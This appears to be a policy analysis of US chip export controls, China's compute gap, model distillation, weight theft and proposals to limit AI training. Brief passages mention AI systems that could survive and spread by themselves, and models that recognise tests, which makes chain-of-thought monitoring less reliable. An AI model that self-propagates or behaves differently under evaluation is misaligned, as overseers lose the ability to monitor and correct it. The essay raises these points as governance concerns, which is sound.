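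Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data center operators also need a license if they start supplying such customers later. Operators that were already supplying them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must also check who owns their customers. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

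BIS measures "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The threshold is 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000:

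12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% utilization, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in just under four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that are linked, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent small amounts of compute from unconnected operators. That would be enough for experiments and serving some customers, but not for a large training run.

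The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high there. US-based companies are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are filed. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

BIS will judge applications to supply Chinese companies case by case, so none of this is a complete ban. Congress may go further, and a law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the rental of chips through cloud services, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Washington Sun reported that, as of December 3, lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill and seeking President Trump's approval.

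### Smuggled chips and the inquiries into Nvidia's customers

Smugglers supplied chips that Chinese companies could neither buy nor rent legally. There is no reliable count, but researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were as powerful as an H100, 140,000 chips would have much more computing capacity than one of China's largest AI data centers has today.

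Chinese chipmakers have also relied on foreign parts. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. These are mostly 910Cs, which are faster than the newer models, so they account for about two-fifths of the compute.

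The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that buys from Nvidia, helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diverted chips. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive.

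The resignation does not show that either company broke the law, but it had political consequences within days. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule on rented chips as the first policy response to the scandal. Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight, so lawmakers had probably not got far with their own inquiries.

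### How much compute China can make

With foreign chips harder to get, Chinese developers depend more on Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the high end of the estimate's uncertainty range.

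Each chip is weak mainly because of the equipment controls. Huawei's manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which costs more and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei's new flagship, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

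Defects also limit how large a chip Huawei can make economically. In the simplest model, the share of processors without a defect is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the processor's area in square centimeters. If D were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 26% of 6.65 cm² processors would be free of defects, compared with 45% of 4 cm² processors. Huawei shrank its processors by this much between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks poor yield was the likely reason.

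But Huawei's chip output currently depends more on memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that millions of Ascend processors a month would need at most 20,000 of them. China's supply of high-bandwidth memory is much more limited. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, began expanding production of it only in 2026. Huawei therefore designed one version of the 950 to use slower, more plentiful memory, and that version makes up half of its planned output for the year.

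Epoch AI projected Huawei's output under different assumptions about memory.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

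The third row describes an implausibly large smuggling operation, worth over $40 billion. The second shows little growth from 2026, because the foreign stockpile will have run out by then. Memory becomes less of an obstacle. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times and its advantage in computation per gigabyte should rise to 9 times, so Huawei's weaker chips will matter almost as much as its shortage of memory. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and total compute until 2030.

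These projections cover only Huawei. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory, so they would not add much to China's total while memory limits production. Demand already exceeds what Huawei can make. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide for that reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

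China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW of data center capacity there, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. Those figures include ordinary data centers, but the gap in power is only a little over twofold, while the gap in chip output is 25-fold.

### One of China's largest sites

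Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the shortage affects a single site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimate that it runs 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the capacity. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

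Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units on each roof, which limit how much heat a building can shed and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of equipment, and three seemed to be running. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. If the buildings are about equal in size, the three use up to 2.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, more than twice OpenAI's average of 1.1. China's plentiful electricity can make up for this inefficiency but not for the shortage of chips.

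### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model, one that anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had not released anything better.

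Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer delay. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. General test scores may understate the gap, because a developer that is behind can tune its models to well-known tests or train them on a leader's outputs.

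Leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. On Anthropic's internal capability index, an unreleased model from November 2026 scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, which came out that month. Anthropic's released models had gained 9.5 points since June, so 6.9 points equals three to four months of progress. Adding all of that to the public gap would overstate the true gap, because Chinese developers also have unreleased models. A true gap of about half a year is still quite plausible.

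A developer can fall six months behind for reasons other than a lack of compute. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the day Raschka made his comparison, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why a large compute gap has produced a small capability gap

Compute and capability are on different scales, so a 25-fold gap in one can correspond to a matter of months in the other. If a follower has the same software as the leader and uses the same share of its compute for training, its delay in years is roughly:

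ln(k) / ln(G)

Here k is the leader's advantage in compute and G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves tenfold, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho judges most likely, G is 40. A 25-fold advantage then means a delay of about ten months for the follower. If software improves only threefold, G is 12 and the delay is about 16 months.

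Both results are longer than the three to seven months that Raschka and Epoch AI measured, a delay that would correspond to only a twofold to ninefold advantage. The results differ partly because Huawei's output is a poor measure of the compute Chinese developers have used. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, credits their success to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models. Chinese developers also bought weakened Nvidia chips legally for years. The controls have made compute more expensive and less reliable for them, but have never cut them off from foreign chips.

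Followers also need less compute because they can copy what worked for the leaders. And final training runs have been small enough for China's own hardware, at least in theory. At 40% utilization, Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. That is more compute than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

In practice it would probably take longer, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

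The shortage has been more visible in the service Chinese companies can offer. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. Publishing the model's weights let other companies run it on their own chips. This spreads the model, but Moonshot loses customers whose payments could have funded its next training run, and test scores don't measure that loss.

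### Early signs of a tighter squeeze

In November 2026, the rental rule coincided with a crackdown by OpenAI and Anthropic on Chinese developers' use of the two companies' model outputs. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship models at Z.AI and DeepSeek, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Because both restrictions tightened at once, the delays cannot show how much the loss of chips matters by itself.

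Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were still two months behind at release, the company's best model would be five months behind on average over a six-month cycle and eight months behind over a 12-month cycle. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap for Chinese models at up to nine months.

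These forecasts come from people with an interest in the outcome, and the cutoff has not happened yet. Overseas operators can still apply for licenses, and those with existing Chinese customers have until February. The effect on models will take longer to appear, because developers trained the models they are releasing now before the rule existed.

### Whether the controls bought time or built up a competitor

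Supporters of the controls argue that they have more effect as training runs get larger. If the leading developers move from runs of 10^26 FLOP to 10^27, Colossus 2 could complete one in less than four weeks, while Horinger would need almost a year. China could build bigger sites, but each would take a large share of the chips it makes. According to Hart, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and it would give DeepSeek only about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The disadvantage would grow further if AI systems took over research, since they would need chips to do it.

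Opponents argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and a strong reason to improve. Chinese developers who could have stayed dependent on Nvidia now help Huawei find and fix faults in its software. The evidence includes DeepSeek's statement in December 2026, reported by TechNode, that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Huawei's chips are better suited to serving models than to training them, because serving depends mostly on memory speed. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Hart reports that China plans to invest $532 billion over five years to reach 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing by 2030. That is the computing power of about 10 million H100s, half of what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

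Huawei also says it can get around the ban on advanced machines by stacking layers of circuits. It plans to make chips equivalent to TSMC's 1.4-nanometer generation by 2031, according to Fortune (2026). That would be three years after TSMC, compared with a gap of about five years now. The target is Huawei's own, the method is unproven, and the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030. SemiAnalysis judges that export controls did not stop Huawei and SMIC from shipping advanced chips but forced them to use methods in which each step adds cost and risk.

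Each side is describing the effect of a different control. Restrictions on selling chips create customers for Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips it can make. For now the limit on production is much the stronger effect, since Huawei cannot fill its domestic orders. Selling China more Nvidia chips would weaken Huawei's hold on the market, but it would also give Chinese developers the compute they most lack.

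The choice therefore depends on when compute will matter most. Epoch AI projects that a faster-growing Chinese chip industry would not come close to Nvidia's output before 2030. If AI surpasses human experts at nearly everything before then, as the AI Futures Project considers quite possible, the controls delay China when compute matters most, and their main drawback, a stronger Chinese chip industry, comes too late to matter. If it takes until the late 2030s, the controls may have given the United States a lead of some months but left it with a competitor it can no longer restrict. Nobody can say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused, because China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022.

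## How developers with little compute catch up

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips than the leaders, partly because a follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. A follower can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers, obtain a finished model, combine chips at many sites, or let a weaker model reason for longer. All of these take some compute, but the amount varies greatly.

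### Published methods

Copying a method saves the compute that went into finding it, but the follower must still pay for its own training run. That cost can fall quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed to these declines.

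Leading developers now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that new methods were by then spreading mainly through employees changing companies. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, still explain much of how they build theirs, so a small group can copy these followers more easily than the leaders.

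### Distillation

Distillation saves a developer much of the compute that went into training the stronger model to produce good answers. DistilBERT took about 3% of the original model's training compute, but it was a smaller copy of a fairly simple model. Recent projects more often start with a capable model and train it in particular skills using a stronger one.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which includes several such projects. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through the set would take:

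6 × 72 billion parameters × 21.5 million tokens ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about six and a half hours on one H100, although a model of this size needs the memory of several. Training the same model from scratch on just one trillion tokens would take more than 40,000 times as much compute. Distillation took so little compute only because Alibaba had already trained a good student model.

Companies have since distilled on a much larger scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*). OpenAI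 made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Distillation is legitimate, and developers routinely use it on their own models. The American companies object to competitors distilling without permission, which their terms of use restrict.

Training on even 151 million exchanges would take little compute. At 1,000 tokens each, one pass with a trillion-parameter model takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in under four weeks.

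Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's overall contribution.

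Some details in the advisory suggest that data from other models played a smaller role than the advisory's summary does. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both models first appeared, so its answers could have helped train only later versions. The advisory also states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but the two models came out about a month apart, so that data probably affected only the last stages of training.

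A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader's continued progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China could achieve with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower with strong research of its own would then catch up, while one that mostly copied answers would soon have no better answers to copy. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

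The leaders can make distillation harder. Anthropic usually shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the US agencies advise companies to look for abnormal use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. But a company that sells access to a model has to give customers its answers, so it cannot stop distillation completely. American developers also copy from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open-weight models.

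### Released and stolen weights

A follower can skip training if it obtains a finished model's weights (its parameters). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The draft agreement to ban large training runs would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is enough to run such a model.

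A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can charge for it, refuse customers and add safeguards later. It permanently loses that control once it releases the weights. Theft has the same effect, and Pilz and colleagues expected rival companies, states and major terrorist groups to attempt it. Deleting a dangerous model might not reassure anyone, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett says no one yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

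Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs compute to use the model widely. At two FLOP per parameter per token, 16 H100s could process at most about 3,200 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model, while 100,000 could process 20 million. Sixteen may be plenty for a small group, but a state would want far more.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging changes with the others, so slower connections are enough. Both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on these methods.

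A training run spread over many sites takes at least as many operations as one on a single cluster, and usually somewhat more because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The method therefore helps a state or company with many small data centers, but not a group with few chips.

Distributed training is a bigger problem for rules that exempt small clusters. Under the draft agreement, one unmonitored cluster would need about five years to complete a training run of the banned size, 10^24 FLOP, but 60 of them could do it in a month if coordinating them caused no loss of efficiency. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for the data traffic between them. A memory limit would help because a model too large for one site is much harder to train over slow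 connections. Lowering the maximum size would mean monitoring many more owners.

### Longer reasoning at inference

A follower can also get more from a weak model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a model of this trade-off in which halving the training compute and doubling the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times the inference compute. The legal thresholds don't account for this because they count only training compute.

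The exchange works over a limited range. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a formula that often fits the results of repeated attempts:

ln(share of problems solved) ≈ a × k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. With illustrative values of −2.3 and −0.5, the model solves 10% of problems in one attempt, 48% in ten, 79% in 100 and 98% in 10,000. Going from 79% to 98% therefore takes 100 times the compute. The developer also needs a way to recognize the correct answer among the attempts.

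A developer pays for training once but pays for the extra reasoning every time it uses the model. Longer reasoning therefore suits a developer that is catching up if it has a few valuable problems to solve, rather than millions of customers to serve. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, it might need a cluster so big that regulators would already be monitoring it.

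### When a frontier run would fit on a graphics card

Software progress makes every one of these routes cheaper, and in time it could let a hobbyist train a model that now needs a data center. A fast consumer graphics card can do about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, a year of work comes to:

1.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

The card would therefore take 50,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If software progress reduces the compute needed for the same result by a factor of g each year, then after ln(50,000) ÷ ln(g) years the card will be able to achieve that result in one year.

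| Software progress per year | Years until the run fits | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 4.7 | Ho's judgment for Epoch AI |
| 3x | 9.8 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study |
| 2.1x | 15 | Gundlach and colleagues, for runs of about 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.9x | 17 | Patel and Han's experiments on small models |
| 1.35x | 36 | Gundlach and colleagues, for runs of 10^16 FLOP |

If graphics cards improved by 40% a year, the first two figures would fall to about 4 and 7.5 years. But the card's memory is too small to hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which would lengthen the wait.

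The wait is longer in the lower rows because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made runs the size of notable 2023 models 3,360 times as efficient over a decade. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. The card's yearly budget is much closer to the larger size, so their results support a wait of 15 years more than one of 36. The wait could be longer than 15 years, though, because much of the 3,360-fold gain came from switching to the Transformer, which the card's owner already has.

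The longer waits are uncertain for two reasons. First, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the 3x figure, tested whether newer methods gain more from added compute and found the effect negligible in its data. Second, researchers may have favored methods that suit large runs because their compute kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers with a fixed amount of compute might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

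No single row of the table is reliable enough to plan around. A regulator can more safely conclude that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP will probably stop being useful well before hobbyists can match today's frontier. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, then in just over two years, 750 H100s could do the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP training run in under a year.

### Wider access and a better frontier

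The leader benefits from the same progress. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described for training data. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

Suppose a leader spends 100 times as much as a follower and efficiency improves tenfold a year. After two years, the follower can train a model as capable as the leader's current one. But by then the leader's unchanged budget buys 100 times as much effective compute as before, so the follower is still two years behind. If the leader also raises its budget, as the largest developers have done, the delay grows.

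New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first at the few developers with the most compute. Governments and companies then have some time to prepare before others catch up. In computer security, for example, these developers' models can find and fix weaknesses before models trained with less compute can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

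The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget now improves accuracy very little. But in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, being slightly better can still decide who wins.

### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

*Meek Models* goes further and argues that the gap between rich and poor developers will eventually close almost everywhere. It compares a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both developers' models follow the scaling law L = 1.7 + 1,070/C^0.155, where C is effective compute. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. These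 values give the following gaps.

| Years after both spend $1,000 | Leader's spending on a run | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years, then narrows because the leader has so little reducible loss left that its extra billions barely matter. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks at about ten years, but the long-run result is the same.

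A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in ability. For example, few tokens in a body of text involve elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's argument is about predicting a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data. They also expect small differences to matter more in direct competition.

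Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of them, later narrowed the claim, proving that the gap always disappears on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, it disappears only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute C (under mild conditions, more slowly than log(log C)).

The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.1%. On a ten-step task, the follower's model succeeds 90% of the time and the leader's 99%. If both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates rise to 99% and 99.9%, and the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9. But the longest task that each model can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693 for the follower and from 693 to 6,931 for the leader, so the gap in task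 length becomes ten times as wide.

Compute controls would therefore only delay a follower that needs a model with a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. They could preserve a lasting lead where longer tasks or faster work always bring more benefit. In a race to build superintelligence, arriving second could be worth very little, even if the two developers' models eventually became equally good. These conclusions assume that followers share in general progress, and followers would take longer to catch up if leaders kept their methods secret.

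Developers with equally good models would still differ in power, because the number of AI workers each can run depends on its chips. In the example above, the owner of 100,000 H100s can run 6,250 copies for every one that the owner of 16 can run. Pilz and colleagues expect that if AI could do research, the largest developers would use their compute to run more automated researchers and improve their efficiency further. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how economic returns change when a developer uses extra inference compute to do more tasks. The number of copies may hardly matter to a small group that wants one dangerous ability, but it could matter more than the quality of each copy to a company or state trying to overtake the leader.

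### How much compute new methods take to invent

A government might hope to slow software progress by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware.

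Many of the 36 innovations had taken very little compute to develop. All the models in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a week's work for the graphics card above. Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though some of these needed many chips for testing. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or to the speed of eight H100s, would have blocked only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits would slow software progress dramatically and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

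The study probably understates the compute that research needs. Papers seldom mention failed experiments, and other teams often ran the larger experiments that showed an idea still worked at scale. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything the leading companies keep secret. OpenAI's large budget for experiments suggests that frontier research costs much more than the published papers imply. Counting innovations also gives a minor change the same weight as the Transformer.

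Researchers under a limit would also run smaller experiments, stop poor ones sooner and look for ideas that need less compute, which supports Barnett's conclusion. But he also found that the FLOP used for an innovation had been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and limits at that level might start to slow progress. A limit on research compute could therefore become more effective over time, as long as the growth reflects what new ideas need and not just how much compute researchers have.

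### What governments might be unable to reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and assumes controls like those in the institute's draft agreement. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or do either after modification.

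| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can survive and spread by itself | | |
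| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software that people can copy. A government can find missing chips, and a new leader can accept inspections, but nobody can take back a better training method once others know it. One development can also lead to another. Untracked chips make distributed training more dangerous, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips someone would need to hide.

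Barnett puts developing a dangerous model in the worst category, even if its owner never releases it. Once the model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because the owner could secretly keep a copy. A model that could automate AI research would be especially hard to contain, since it could discover better algorithms without any large training run.

His categories are judgments, and he gives no probabilities or dates. He argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. His proposals are much milder than a ban and include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing reliable monitoring, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. He would also have small customers rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them,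 so that the hardware stays in a few large data centers. That would preserve a government's ability to cut off compute later, but it would not restrict methods and weights that are already public.

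## Limits on capability and research instead of compute

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a ban on larger training runs would not have stopped them. If better methods now drive most progress, a limit on compute leaves much of it unrestricted. Some researchers therefore want to limit how capable models may become, or the research that improves them.

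### What a limit on loss would add

Pretraining loss depends on both training compute and software efficiency, and a compute limit caps only the first. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a 10^26 FLOP run two years from now will match a 10^28 FLOP run today. A limit on loss caps the product of the two, so developers cannot get around it with better pretraining methods. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for slowing AI than compute alone.

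However, the compute needed to reach the limit would keep falling. Suppose a run at the limit takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required fell tenfold each year, then four years from now 16 H100s could complete an equivalent run in 18 days. Followers would catch up while the leaders waited at the limit, and whoever enforced it would eventually have to monitor very small clusters.

### Pachocki's proposal

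In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On November 22, he suggested slowing down by having developers agree on "common limits," based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. An industry standard would set the first limit and what developers had to achieve before crossing it, and further limits would follow.

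Pachocki's example of an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes out and looks for signs of misbehavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full his explanation of the urgency. He expects current ways of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls, partly because models increasingly recognize tests. He also argues that loss is a useful measure regardless of how much of the research AI does.

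Developers would have little time to agree. At the recent pace that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would need about five months to cut its models' loss from 0.76, where they began to solve open problems in mathematics, to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

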